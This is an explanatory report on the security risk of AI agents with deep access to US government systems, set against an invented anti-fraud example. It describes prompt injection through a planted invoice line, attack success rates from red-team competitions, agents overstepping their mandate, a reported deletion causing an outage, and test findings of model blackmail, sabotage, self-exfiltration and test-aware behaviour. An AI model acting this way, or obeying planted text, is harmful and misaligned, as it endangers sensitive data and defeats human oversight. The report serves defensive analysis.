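# AI Agents with Deep Access to Government Tools: the Security Risk and How Agencies Could Detect Overstepping

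## How an AI agent works inside an agency, and what its mandate is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human direction in between. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. Typical jobs for an agent include replying to emails, updating software and drafting a report from collected sources, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies now run such agents, or the models that power them, on some of the systems where their staff work, and they plan to expand this use considerably. An embedded agent is one that works inside an agency's own systems, with access the agency has granted.

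Agencies have long had to worry about employees who misuse their access and about flawed software. An embedded agent raises both concerns. It has access much as an employee does, runs at the speed of software, and works from ordinary-language instructions that leave a lot open to interpretation. Whether that makes it a security risk, and how an agency could tell that it had exceeded its authority, depend on how agents work.

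### How an agent carries out a task

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that describes the available tools to the model, checks the model's output for requests to use them, carries out those requests and returns the results. Each use of a tool, such as querying a database, sending an email or running a command on a computer, is called a tool call.

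Take an invented example. A government anti-fraud office runs an agent that can search the office's case files, query a database of financial records, read incoming documents, run code and send email. An investigator has an open case on a building firm that may have billed the housing ministry for repairs it never made. She asks the agent to check last year's invoices against the firm's payments and draft a summary. What happens next goes roughly like this:

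1. The software passes the model her request, the office's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a plan. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text the chain of thought.
3. The model produces its first tool call, a search of the case files for the firm's name. The software checks that the agent's account may run such a search, runs it and returns fourteen documents.
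4. The model reads them. The invoices mention a subcontractor whom nobody in the file has identified, so the next tool call is a query to the financial-records database about the subcontractor's account.
5. The result comes back. The model runs a short piece of code to match dates and amounts, finds three payments with no matching work, and queries the database again.

The cycle continues until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit the operator set. The agent may have made two hundred tool calls in response to the investigator's one sentence, and she chose none of them.

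The model reaches the database only through the surrounding software, which uses an account that the office set up, so the agent can open anything that account can. The same software can keep an action log, which records every tool call with its time, the identity behind it, the data it touched and the authority for it. Everything the model reads reaches it as text, including the investigator's request, the office's instructions, the case file and an invoice that the suspect wrote. Nothing guarantees that the model will treat the invoice only as evidence. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats that text as an instruction.

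### What the agent may do, and what the software lets it do

An agent's mandate is what it is entitled to do under the law, the agency's own rules and the task it has been given. The law sets what the agency may do, with whose data and on what grounds. The agency's rules narrow this by specifying, for example, which searches need a supervisor's approval and whether only human officers may write to a bank. The task narrows it again, in the example to one firm and one year of invoices. An action falls within the mandate only if all three allow it, so an investigator's broadly worded request cannot authorize anything the law forbids.

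An agent's permissions are what the software technically allows it to do, which may be much more than its mandate covers. Overstepping means any action outside the mandate, whatever the cause and even if the software permitted it.

Suppose the payments lead the fraud agent to the firm's director, and the director's account shows a monthly transfer to her sister. The agent queries five years of the sister's bank records. The query runs because the agent's account covers the whole database. The office could not know in advance whose records a case would need, and the database restricts who may search it but has no field for the reason. Suppose also that the law lets the office pull financial records only on people under documented suspicion, that the office's rules require a supervisor's approval before an investigation extends to a new person, and that the investigator asked about one firm.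 The query then violates all three layers of the mandate but produces no error message. In the action log it looks like the forty legitimate queries around it, with the same tool, account and format. Someone would have to compare it with the case file and the rules to see anything wrong.

Many oversteps violate only part of the mandate. If the agent looks at the firm's payments from three years ago, it may break no law or office rule but still go beyond its task. If it emails the bank to ask who owns an account, it serves the task and perhaps breaks no law, but it oversteps if the office allows only its officers to contact outsiders. If the investigator asks for her own tenant's records, the agent can follow her instruction exactly and still act outside its mandate, because she had no authority to give that instruction.

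In one case from industry, an AI agent had permission to do more than whoever assigned its task presumably wanted. Breaking Defense, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro, an agent from Amazon Web Services, purportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a software service was to delete it and start over. The agent could do this without asking anyone, and a 13-hour outage followed.

Software also tends to grant access source by source, while an agent's output can draw on all the sources at once. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* recounts a hypothetical from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom. A military organisation gives an AI system maintenance schedules, supply-chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely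 to face readiness problems over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained. Lee has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but his reasoning holds up. The agency's rules might well restrict the assessment more tightly than any of the inputs, yet a check that looks at tool calls one at a time would pass them all, because each read was permitted.

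### Four causes of overstepping

An agent can go outside its mandate through its own choices or mistakes, as when the model tries to get the sister's records because more data looks useful. An outsider can steer it, for instance by hiding an instruction in an invoice from the building firm. An official can misuse it by setting a task he has no authority to set. A supplier may have altered the model or the software around it, so that the agent behaves in ways the agency never asked for.

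Any of these could produce the same query on the sister's bank account, and the action log entry might be identical each time, but each would need a different response. Retraining the agent won't fix the problem if an investigator was at fault, and neither will blaming an investigator for something an outsider planted.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, divides the agent's own failures into misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend. A mistake requires no such goal. For example, a model might attach the wrong file to an email, an accidental disclosure that security staff call a spill. The two are harder to tell apart in the fraud office. A model that queried the sister's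 account may have put thoroughness above a rule it had been given, or it may have misread the rule. The office needs to catch the query in either case, but it would want to know which had happened before it switched the agent back on.

### What agencies have deployed by late 2026

The best-documented deployment is GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Two months after launch, the Pentagon reported more than one million unique users (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), and by the end of August it was reporting more than 1.7 million.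 These totals include everyone who has joined since the launch, so they don't show how many people use the platform on a working day.

Agents arrived on GenAI.mil in the spring of 2026 with Agent Designer, a Gemini tool that lets users build an agent by describing it in plain language, without programming. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says the agents can carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared with a whole team. It suggests that comptrollers, the department's financial officers, could build apps to analyse financial data. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, staff had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions, each being a single use of one agent by one user. That is an average of about eleven sessions per agent, but a popular agent can account for thousands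 of sessions in a week, so many of the others must have seen hardly any use. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, the tool's supplier, gives a later figure of more than half a million agents.

Some of the most popular agents draft standard staff paperwork, such as after-action reports and formal estimates of what an operation will require, the Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. Users are supposed to review the drafts before submitting them. Other agents describe images, or analyse financial data and strategy documents. The number of agents is a poor guide to the danger, because one agent with free access to an investigations database may pose more risk than thousands of drafting aids with access to little beyond what their users upload. The published totals do not group agents by what they can access.

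What an agent can reach depends partly on the network it runs on. *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, in the Washington Examiner, explains that the Pentagon sorts cloud systems by Impact Level, a set of security classes under the Defense Information Systems Agency. GenAI.mil's models and agents are cleared to run at Level 5, the highest for sensitive unclassified information. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited the Level 5 authorisation as proof of rigorous security controls. That may be true, but an Impact Level rates a system for the data it may hold, and the fraud agent's query about the sister would be just as far outside its mandate on a fully accredited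 system.

The public record on classified networks consists mostly of announcements. In May 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) that "will provide resources" to deploy their AI at Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network reported at the time that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI models "are now deployed" on these networks, but they apparently rely on the same release, and its future-tense wording doesn't establish that deployment has happened.

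There is better evidence of sensitive use for Claude, an Anthropic model that was not among the eight. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that analysts were still using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations related to Iran until about late September 2026, through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and other data for the Pentagon. Analysts took satellite images and drone footage from Maven and fed them to language models, which helped to identify targets and wrote summaries that went up the chain of command. This account comes from *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, an article in the Brazilian outlet Ubiratã Online that relays the BBC's reporting, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. The Pentagon has since ended its use of Anthropic's products. Pistillo and colleagues also cite press reports that the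 National Security Agency uses limited-release models for cybersecurity work, mainly to scan systems for exploitable weaknesses.

The CIA has spoken mainly about plans. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for analysts to review. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives the timing only as the coming years, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes Ellis as saying that all the platforms would have them within two years. He also said that officers would manage teams of agents within a decade. The coworkers he described would need to read a lot but send or change little, so their permissions could stay fairly narrow. A team of agents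 under one officer would probably need broader ones. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reported that Ellis said in September that the agency was already giving officers advanced models, but the article does not specify which models or what they could access.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts differ on how much of the work was automated. Semafor reported that the report was written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted the event where Ellis spoke, calls it "AI-assisted". Defense One reported only that the agency used AI to generate it. An AI-assisted report might be an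 analyst's work with some machine drafting, whereas a fully autonomous one implies that software chose the sources and drew the conclusions. Neither Semafor nor Defense One reported the subject, or whether an officer checked the text before anyone relied on it. The safe reading is that a model wrote the text and that the amount of human work around it is unknown.

Osiris, a generative AI platform made by the CIA, is already used across all 18 American intelligence agencies, according to *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026). It summarizes large amounts of publicly available material. On that description, it is closer to a research assistant than to an agent, because it does not act on other systems.

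This record contains little about law enforcement. A Pentagon task force worked with personnel from the FBI, the Coast Guard (part of the Department of Homeland Security) and the military to build a "Spot Report Agent" for the White House's World Cup task force. Its lead, Captain Ryan Hetrick, told the conference that MeriTalk covered in November that the agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The FBI's involvement does not establish that the agent can search FBI case files. Among allies, Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, according to Semafor, which does not say what for.

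In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided tools for classifying and declassifying documents, with a limited version due within 180 days, by early April 2027. The pilot would bring AI closer to controlling access, because classification labels govern who may read what. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* adds that, if the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. An error in it would then affect every person and agent whose access depends on the labels.

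Among the systems that officials have described publicly, Army Cyber Command's come closest to agents that act on live networks. The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for a few jobs, including data engineer and exploitation analyst. The agents first worked in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and humans have since gradually let them into the Army's part of the defence network. On 12 October the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that his staff had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, though the team has not yet been fielded. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him saying that all the work has a human in the loop for now. For each job, his staff ask whether the agent may do it alone or whether "it is still something a human should check". In effect, these decisions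 set the agency's layer of the mandate, and the staff are making them week by week while the agents are already working.

The Army wants to go further. Under Project Griffin, it planned to award two contracts in mid-October for agents that respond to attacks on its networks before a human can act, though it has not decided which responses to allow. Eubank, a commander describing his own programme, said that none of the command's agents had yet strayed. The reliability of that claim depends on whether the people who check the agents daily would detect one that had. His staff limit the agents to basic work at first. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes his explanation from DefenseScoop: "We're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator."

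## The case for treating the AI as an insider

Eubank's comparison of AI agents with human operators implies more work than he mentioned. Agencies investigate people before giving them access to secrets, keep checking on them while they hold a clearance, and monitor what they do on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to do much the same with AI models. They argue that an embedded agent now fits the security definition of an insider, which is someone with authorised access who could use it to harm the organisation.

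### Authorised access and the capacity for harm

The argument starts from the American policy definition of an insider threat, which since 2012 has covered harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly". A clerk who emails a secret file to the wrong address is therefore an insider threat, and so is an official who leaks one because he thinks the public ought to see it. The same definition can be applied to AI without settling whether a model has intentions. If the anti-fraud agent sends the building firm's case file to the firm, the office has lost control of the file whether or not the model meant to disclose it.

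The next premise is that the agent has an insider's access. The rules that Pistillo and colleagues cite cover access to networks, facilities and personnel as well as documents, and an insider's "special understanding" of an organisation can count too. An agent that kept notes across a few hundred fraud cases could gain some of that understanding, such as which payments trigger further review. Agencies' disclosures support this premise strongly for the Pentagon's unclassified systems and less strongly for its classified ones.

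The remaining premise concerns conduct. In tests, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues match these behaviours to categories that security manuals already use for people. Covertly passing classified material to an outsider could be an unauthorised disclosure. Deleting code to stop a system from working could be "virtual sabotage", a term used by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American organisations on insider threats. If a model copied out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that might even count as theft of government or contractor property.

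Pistillo and colleagues conclude that agencies should test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously while it is in use, and add controls that limit the harm if testing and monitoring both fail. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviours would lead to a model losing its access, and who would revoke it.

The definition supports this conclusion more than the test results do. If unwitting harm is enough, an agent with broad access that makes ordinary mistakes is already an insider risk, and Amazon's Kiro would qualify without any hidden goal. An agency could dismiss every laboratory finding about misaligned models and still have good reason to vet and monitor its agents. But such a broad definition doesn't indicate how large the risk is. If the word "person" is set aside, it would also cover a backup script with a bug, although nobody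 can list beforehand everything an agent might do with its access, as they could for the script.

### Rules that define an insider as a person

Most American rules on insider threats are written for humans. Pistillo and colleagues note that section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and the Pentagon's instruction on its insider threat programme both refer to "a person", and that the operating manual for cleared contractors refers to "personnel". CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* uses similar language. An office that must act on reports about a worrying employee may therefore have no duty to act on a report about a worrying AI agent, and no procedure for doing so.

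The official guidance of 2026 does not close this gap. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks contractors' insider threat programmes, and its *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) sets out the minimum standards as of May. Contractors must appoint a senior official, gather and report signs of a threat, and train every cleared employee before access and annually after that. The letter does not mention AI. In September, CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for the first time since 2020. According to both SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine, the new edition discusses AI only as something people use to manipulate or deceive employees.

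Parts of the government have noticed the problem. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a DCSA bulletin reporting that 44% of the organisations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing.

Congress has several relevant bills, though none had become law by mid-November. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require the intelligence community's chief AI officer to review whether agencies adequately manage agents' access to information, and the Director of National Intelligence to issue policy guidance on agents. But Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that the chief AI officer's post had no basis in statute and that it was unclear whether anyone held it.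 The House version of the bill would formally create the post.

The House's defence bill comes closer to addressing the problem. It would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Mondaq explains that an incident would include an AI system that "operates outside approved guardrails", which is close to overstepping as defined earlier. The programme would collect reports only after something had gone wrong and someone had noticed. The House passed the bill in July, but Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version as of 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The older meaning of "insider" persists in an amendment offered to the same bill. Jackson's *Insider Threat Risk Assessment and Voluntary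 Guidance for Certain Artificial Intelligence Contractors* proposed guidance on insider threats at AI companies, meaning staff who might harm the AI systems.

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, suggests replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition of an insider. That would bring agents under the rules, but it would also give them duties that make no sense for software, such as taking an annual awareness course. Agencies would need new, separate requirements for agents.

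Companies seem to have moved ahead of the government. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, which sells security products, 78% said they include AI agents and other machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) adds that respondents attributed most insider incidents to people, with an average of 43% attributed to careless people, 29% to malicious people, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

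The gap in these definitions probably affects who investigates AI agents more than whether they are monitored, since the wording doesn't stop an agency from recording what its AI agents do. If the insider threat team handles only people and the cybersecurity team looks mainly for intruders, neither team may be responsible for a query like the one on the sister's bank account.

### Distorting a judgment without stealing anything

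In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) is less concerned with leaks, sabotage and theft than with harm that leaves nothing missing or broken. She worries that an agent that prepares material for analysts will select some reports, rank them, and frame what remains uncertain before an analyst starts to think. Graves teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, and approaches AI through counterintelligence, the work of protecting an intelligence service from spies and traitors.

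Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether a hostile state is about to test a missile. The agent reads forty reports but leaves out five that describe fuel trucks arriving at the launch site, because they conflict with the other thirty-five. Its summary is fluent and cites real sources. The analyst writes that a test is unlikely, and a minister reads this as if it came directly from the evidence. The agent had permission to open all forty reports and the action log shows that it did, so checking permissions and the log would not reveal the omission.

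Graves compares this with the position of Kim Philby, the senior MI6 officer who spied for the Soviet Union for decades. Philby ran the section that worked against Soviet intelligence and later became MI6's chief liaison with the American services in Washington. He could see whom his colleagues suspected, which sources they believed, and how they turned reports into judgments. An insider in his position could do damage beyond passing secrets. An AI agent could hold a similar position without being loyal to a foreign power.

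Graves's other historical case, the attack on Israel in October 1973, involves no traitor. Israeli intelligence had many signs that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war, but discounted them because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. This supports her claim that a bad frame can do as much damage as a missing fact. It also shows that human analysts can adopt a bad frame without an AI's help, so the fair comparison for an agent is an ordinary analyst with ordinary biases. An agent could be worse in one respect, because forty analysts who start from the same model's summaries may all miss the fuel trucks. If they read for themselves, they may make different mistakes, and colleagues may catch some of them.

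A slant might come from the text a model was trained on. Anthropic has suggested that Claude's attempts at blackmail in tests echoed fiction about machines that resist being switched off. Graves takes this explanation seriously and asks what else models may have absorbed from the internet, such as misinformation or a general expectation of disaster. She offers no case in which a deployed agent has slanted intelligence, but the mechanism she describes is plausible, and the agency most exposed to it would have trouble knowing that its intelligence had been slanted.

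She reserves counterintelligence for cases where a system has trusted access, some discretion, and influence over what the institution believes, while its workings remain hard to inspect. She treats an invented fact as an accuracy problem, a failed benchmark as a performance problem, and a break-in through a software flaw as a cybersecurity problem. The boundary is blurry in practice, because a single summary that omits the fuel trucks looks like poor work, and only a pattern across many summaries would suggest a counterintelligence problem.

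Whether a slanted summary counts as overstepping depends on the agency's rules. In American intelligence agencies, a directive called ICD 203 already sets standards for analysis. The Senate bill would write it into law, so a summary that hid contrary evidence might then breach the legal layer of an agent's mandate as well as the agency's own rules.

### What an AI counterintelligence officer would do

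To deal with this, Graves proposes a new post, the AI counterintelligence officer. The officer would work for the agency, not the supplier, and would have a clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to follow what model auditors find. The officer would start each day by checking which agents touched which datasets, which finished products they helped to shape, and whether they behaved differently on high-stakes work than on routine work. The officer would also compare an agent's visible answers with the results from tools that read the model's internal activity. Graves expects most anomalies to turn out innocent.

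The officer would also re-vet models periodically, as agencies reinvestigate cleared staff. Even if a model had passed its tests at purchase, the officer would give it new ones that took into account the current threat, any changes to its training, failures that laboratories had since discovered, and the work it was now doing.

The officer's least familiar duty would be tracing an agent's influence after it had proved unreliable. If an agency found in October that an agent had played down reporting from one region since April, the supplier could correct the model, but six months of assessments would still be in circulation. The officer would have to find out which of them the agent had shaped, which decisions had relied on them, and whether the agency had passed any of their judgments to allies. Graves argues that no company can do this, because a company cannot recall an intelligence estimate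 and does not know what depended on it.

Reopening assessments in this way would require records that agencies may not keep. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. Labels would help, but a label on the missile assessment would show only that an agent had worked on it. To find the omission, the officer would need the forty reports as well as the summary. An agency that had stored the inputs could also rerun the task on a corrected model and compare the results, which it could not do with a human analyst who had retired.

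Pentagon staff have also built too many agents for any team of officers to review them all. An agency would have to start with the agents that have the widest access or the most influence on finished analysis, so it would first need a list of what each agent can reach.

### What carries over from vetting staff

Background vetting carries over least directly. American adjudicators judge clearance candidates against common guidelines that cover matters such as debts, drug use and foreign ties, none of which a model has. The nearest equivalent to a life history is the record of how the supplier trained the model, and the nearest equivalent to an interview is a test. A test is much better than an interview in one way, because an agency can give a model the same opportunity to overstep a thousand times with small variations. But the same model may behave differently with different instructions,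 tools or data, so an agency would have to clear the whole combination and not just the model.

A test may also miss a model that behaves well only during testing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls such a model an "agentic insider threat" and argues that no test before deployment can detect it. That is true by definition, since the term covers only models that pass. The argument does not show how common these models are, but it is a good reason for an agency not to rely on a single clearance at the time of purchase.

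Continuous vetting fits models better. For staff, it means regular checks for events such as an arrest or a sudden debt. The comparable events for a model are an update, a new tool or access to a new database. These are easier to spot than a person's private troubles, provided the supplier announces its updates. They may also bring bigger changes, because a supplier can replace a model over a weekend with one that has the same access but different judgment, and an employee's judgment does not change that suddenly.

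User activity monitoring, the recording and review of what people do on a network, is the easiest insider-threat practice to apply to agents. Help Net Security reports that the most common obstacle to detecting insider incidents in the Trellix survey was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, named by 46% of respondents. An agent has no privacy of its own, although its records will contain its users' requests and the personal data it reads. However, reviewers can't rely on their sense of what looks unusual for a person. Opening two hundred files at three in the morning would draw attention to an employee but may be normal work for an agent.

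Other parts of insider-threat practice do not apply to a model. Managers are supposed to notice an employee with a grievance and step in before it gets worse. DCSA expects contractors' programmes to deter threats as well as detect them, and deterrence works on people because they fear losing a career or going to prison. There is no reason to suppose a model would weigh those penalties as a person does.

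Agencies should also not expect too much of the personnel security practices they would be copying. RUSI describes many of them as having little solid basis in evidence, and the best-known spy cases support that view. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence and spied for Moscow for more than two decades. Routine monitoring did not expose him, and the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. At the CIA, Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his salary, and his colleagues missed or explained away the warning signs. Investigators eventually caught him through his finances, source reporting and an interagency inquiry. Graves argues that both cases show a trusted insider who understands the checks can influence what they reveal. Some of the evidence that exposed these men would not exist for a model that had gone wrong by itself,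 because it would have no bank account and no handlers whose files could give it away.

### How far the comparison holds

An agency can pause a model, copy it, study its training data and examine part of its internal activity, none of which it could do to an officer. Graves sensibly concludes that an agency that could have inspected a trusted system and chose not to will find that choice hard to defend. However, the ability to inspect a model depends largely on the contract, and an agency that uses a model only through a supplier's service may not be able to look inside it.

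When the FBI arrested Hanssen, it had no special reason to suspect the officer at the next desk, but if an AI agent has a flaw that comes from its underlying model, every other agent on that model may share it. If a flaw appeared in one session out of ten thousand, it would have appeared about 110 times in the 1.1 million sessions that the Pentagon counted by mid-April. A second copy of the model would be a weaker check on the first than a second officer would be on a colleague, because both copies could have the same blind spot. However, a flaw that appears 110 times leaves more traces than a lone spy does, and one correction may remove it from every copy.

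These differences bear on Pistillo and colleagues' boldest claim, that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. The claim is reasonable for the harm itself, since a source whose name has leaked is in the same danger whether an analyst or an agent leaked it. They have much less evidence about likelihood, and they acknowledge that misbehaviour in controlled adversarial tests does not necessarily mean that models will behave that way in deployment. In most of the cases they cite from outside the laboratory, an agent deleted emails, a database or a hard drive. Those are serious failures, but they resemble the Kiro incident more than Hanssen's espionage.

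Pistillo and colleagues go further and suggest that AI may pose a greater risk than human insiders, because programmes exist to catch human insiders but not AI. They could be right, but the claim needs an estimate of how often deployed agents misuse their access, and they don't give one. They also leave out the security reviews that agencies already apply to software. The tests do show that some models can cause this kind of harm. Combined with broad access, that is enough to justify checking on them, much as agencies vet every applicant for a clearance without assuming that most are spies.

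People have been quicker to call AI agents insiders than to develop distinct ways of dealing with them as insiders. At an industry event on 2 December, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned agencies that an agent could be "the most dangerous insider threat you're ever going to face". MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* reports that he and the other speakers recommended giving each agent its own identity, blocking connections by default, granting permissions only for the current task, and making sure that someone can switch the agent off quickly. A security engineer could recommend all of these measures without thinking of the agent as an insider.

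## The case for treating the AI as software with too many permissions

The agencies that defend government networks start from that engineer's position. They argue that an agent's permissions limit the harm it can do, whatever it is trying to achieve, and that organisations already know how to control permissions. They make this argument most fully in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the New Zealand centre's notice of the guidance, dates it to 1 May 2026.

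The six agencies describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems", because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks. They want organisations to secure agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. They list as risks that a model may pursue the wrong goal or deceive its operators, but their main remedy, restricting the agent's permissions, works even if nobody knows why an agent misbehaves. If the fraud agent's account cannot delete a case file, the file is safe whether the model is misaligned or confused.

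### Five classes of risk

The guidance divides the risks into five classes and gives an invented example of each.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its work requires. In the example, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, which the logs attribute to the trusted agent. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a privileged program to act for them.

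Design and configuration risks come from building a system carelessly. For example, a customer-support agent might include another company's scheduling component without anyone having properly reviewed what that component can access. The agent checks its authority at start-up and keeps relying on that result. If an attacker compromises the component, the agent carries out account changes that should each require a new check. Weak barriers between systems then let the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

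Behaviour risks include misalignment, deception and unexpected abilities. The agencies mention an agent that is told to keep a system running and switches off security updates because they require a restart. Their full example is an odd choice for this class, though. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT staff asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. This agent has no hidden goal and is obeying the wrong person. Narrower permissions would have stopped it, so the example makes the whole class look easier to fix than it is.

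Structural risks come from the links between agents. In one example, a small coordination flaw makes several agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents invent results, others accept them as true, and one picks a malicious tool that exposes sensitive data. An accountability risk arises when nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused a failure, for example when several agents work together on approving payments or updating records.

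Excess access explains what goes wrong with the procurement, support and patching agents, but not the accountability example. In that example, each agent already works within a limited scope, and dividing the work among them helps to hide the cause. Splitting a task among several agents with few permissions each is a standard remedy for excess access, but it can make an overstep harder to trace.

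The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say organisations should consider whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a process of little value may carry less risk than automating it.

### An instruction inside the evidence

Prompt injection is the best support for this view, because the damage depends directly on what the agent can access. Suppose the building firm suspects an investigation and hides a line in an invoice asking for the case file to be sent to an outside address. The fraud agent opens the invoice because the investigator asked it to check invoices. If it treats the line as an instruction, it can leak the file without the firm breaking into anything, since it can already read the file and send email. An agent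 without an email tool could have read the same line without leaking the file.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers learned to prevent this reliably by sending their own commands separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C explains why the same fix does not work for prompt injection.

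A language model has no such separation. It reads everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to favour the operator's instructions, or mark the invoice as data, but this only makes attacks less likely to work. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

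David C advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which whoever wrote a document the agent reads can use the agent's tools directly. He suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. That is awkward for police and intelligence agencies, because much of their work is reading what suspects and adversaries write.

### How often planted instructions work

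Measured success rates for prompt injection attacks range from zero to 99%, depending on the model, its safeguards and the attacker's persistence. Early tests used fixed sets of attacks, and by mid-2025 the leading models resisted them. Nasr and colleagues then let attackers adapt to twelve popular defences, and success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

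In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI developers and British and American government institutes to measure how well people can attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attackers still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam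 Model Technical Report* (2026).

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent, because real attackers know less about their target. That bound may be too low. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the same arena, compared with 13% for human testers.

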